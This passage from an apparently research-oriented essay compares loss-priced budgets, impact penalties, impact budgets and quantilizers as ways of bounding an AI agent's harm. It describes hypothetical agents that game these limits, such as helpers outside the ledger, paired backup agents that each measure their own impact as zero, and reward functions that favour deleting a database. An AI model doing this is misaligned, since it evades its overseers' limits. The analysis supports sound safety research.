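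Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a mixture of refundable and final orders. The loss-priced budget let through 1.8 times as much value as a shared cap on the orders' face value. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the order types were more alike.

An impact penalty doesn't cap the agents' combined impact. If each purchase is worth 100 and has an impact of 30, all fifty agents buy, and the total impact is 1,500. The penalty can even fall to zero if the supplier has stock for only 20 orders and any agent that holds back leaves its share to another. Each agent can then correctly calculate that doing nothing would lead to the same 20 orders, so its own purchase has no impact. Arbital describes a similar problem with two AIs that would each take over if the other stopped, and credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing it.

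**The open valve.** Turning the valve a quarter turn against a resistance of 1 N·m takes 1.6 J. If 10 litres a minute then flow for eight hours, the room receives 4,800 litres. The loss-priced budget has to charge for all 4,800 litres before the valve opens. But Mohammadi and Bindschaedler define the charge over a period that the operator chooses, and a one-hour period would cover only 600 litres.

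An impact penalty that measures effects only one step ahead misses the flood, as it misses the vase on the conveyor belt. If the penalty instead simulates the arm doing nothing after it opens the valve, it counts the flood, but it also penalises an arm that plans to close the valve again. Lindner and colleagues suggest predicting what the arm will actually do next, but that prediction would miss the flood if someone switched the arm off while the valve was open.

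**The helper.** Agent Contracts requires helpers to draw on their parent's allowance. This works if every helper has to go through the same ledger, but a helper on another company's server doesn't have to. Arbital adds a two-task version of the helper objection to impact penalties. During the first task, the agent builds a backup agent that shares the work, and the result is the same as if it had worked alone. During the second, each agent can count on the other to do the job if it doesn't, so both measure their own impact as almost zero.

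The obvious fix is to make the agent count how its present actions affect its impact in later tasks, but Arbital points out that this creates new incentives. For example, the agent might set up a system to control the weather so that its later actions disturb the weather less.

### Both methods need a measure of harm

The joule and count budgets are easy to enforce because a program can measure the quantities they use, but those quantities are weak indicators of harm. A loss-priced budget does better in most of the cases because its charges estimate harm, which an impact penalty must also do. Chen's tolls even have a baseline, since the program sets the charge for each action by comparing it with the safe default.

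Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call pricing the central open problem. They suggest that a charge may need several numbers, because leaked data, lost service and damaged reputations don't convert easily into dollars. Impact penalties have a similar difficulty, since their measures don't separate good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent under such a penalty would avoid using a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air if it discovered one.

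An impact penalty needs a broader measure than a budget does, because it has to score everything the agent could do. A budget needs charges only for the actions that pass through its ledger, which might be just refunds. The penalty's broader measure can discourage a harmful action that nobody listed, whereas a single action charged too little for the harm it does can invalidate the budget's harm-per-charge bound.

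A designer can also combine the two by setting a budget in units of an impact measure. Before each action, a program outside the agent calculates the action's impact, adds it to a running total and blocks the action if the total would exceed the budget. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* lists several uses for such a measure, including as a safety protocol and as a limit on the influence of early AI systems built for narrow tasks. An impact budget would suit either purpose.

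Under this scheme, the agent cannot exceed its impact budget, no matter how large the reward. Whether the budget works still depends on how impact is measured. With relative reachability, which counts how many states become harder to reach, the first broken vase in the earlier example uses 0.67 units and the second uses 0.22. A budget of 0.7 therefore stops the agent after one vase, but a budget of 1 never stops it, because the total stays below 1 for any number of vases.

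A bad measure can also cause opposite failures under the two methods. Arbital describes a measure under which everything has the maximum impact, because every movement eventually affects everything else. Subtracting the same penalty from every option doesn't change their order, so the agent behaves as if it had no penalty. A budget in the same units would block every action, making the agent useless, but its owner would notice at once.

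People can also use the measure without a fixed ceiling. Arbital suggests showing operators all of a plan's large effects, sorted by size, so that they can approve the ones they want. The system then doesn't have to tell good effects from bad ones, but the measure has to detect every large effect.

### Quantilization

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a method that needs no measure of harm. It starts from a trusted pattern of behaviour, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It then ranks these actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q=0.1$, it picks from the top 10%.

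Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted behaviour, $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer, and $c(a)\ge0$ its cost. Then

$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}\quad\text{for every }a,$$

$$\mathbb E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb E_D[c]}{q}.$$

The first line holds because the quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions and divides the probabilities of the rest by $q$ so that they sum to 1. The second line follows from multiplying the first by the cost and summing over actions. If a person's actions do $3 of unnoticed damage on average, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ does at most $30 on average.

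The proof holds for every kind of harm, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose a flawed reward function gives its highest score to deleting the customer database, which a person would do once in 100,000 commands. An agent that maximises the reward deletes the database at the first opportunity, while the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000 commands. The same argument limits how often the quantilizer builds a dangerous helper, as long as the trusted behaviour rarely includes building one.

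A program outside the network can enforce this rule. It draws 100 actions from the trusted policy, ranks them and picks one of the best ten at random. Each draw has at most a one in ten chance of being picked, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as under the trusted policy, even if the ranking comes from a network that nobody can inspect.

The main weakness of a quantilizer is that the trusted behaviour has to be safe already. If 1% of a person's actions are disastrous and the reward function ranks them highly, 10% of the actions of a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ can be disastrous. A smaller $q$ selects actions with higher stated reward but weakens the bound. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If harm comes only from a particular combination of two actions, two choices with $q=0.1$ can make that combination 100 times as likely. For a combination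 of ten actions, the factor can reach ten billion.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies another condition for the guarantee on overall performance, an upper limit on the benefits that the stated reward leaves out. Without this limit, only exact imitation of a person has a guarantee, because large hidden benefits in the person's behaviour could be offsetting equally large hidden harms, and the quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits.

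Carey tested quantilizers on a car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a misleading reward. In all three, they achieved better true scores than agents trained to maximise that reward. However, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and in the other two the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee applied only to the pinball game, and even there the networks merely approximated a true quantilizer.

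Quantilization also limits expected harm per decision, not total harm. At a rate of one deletion per 10,000 commands, an agent that runs 10,000 commands a day could delete the database about once a day. A count budget of 500 commands would limit the expected number of deletions to 0.05.
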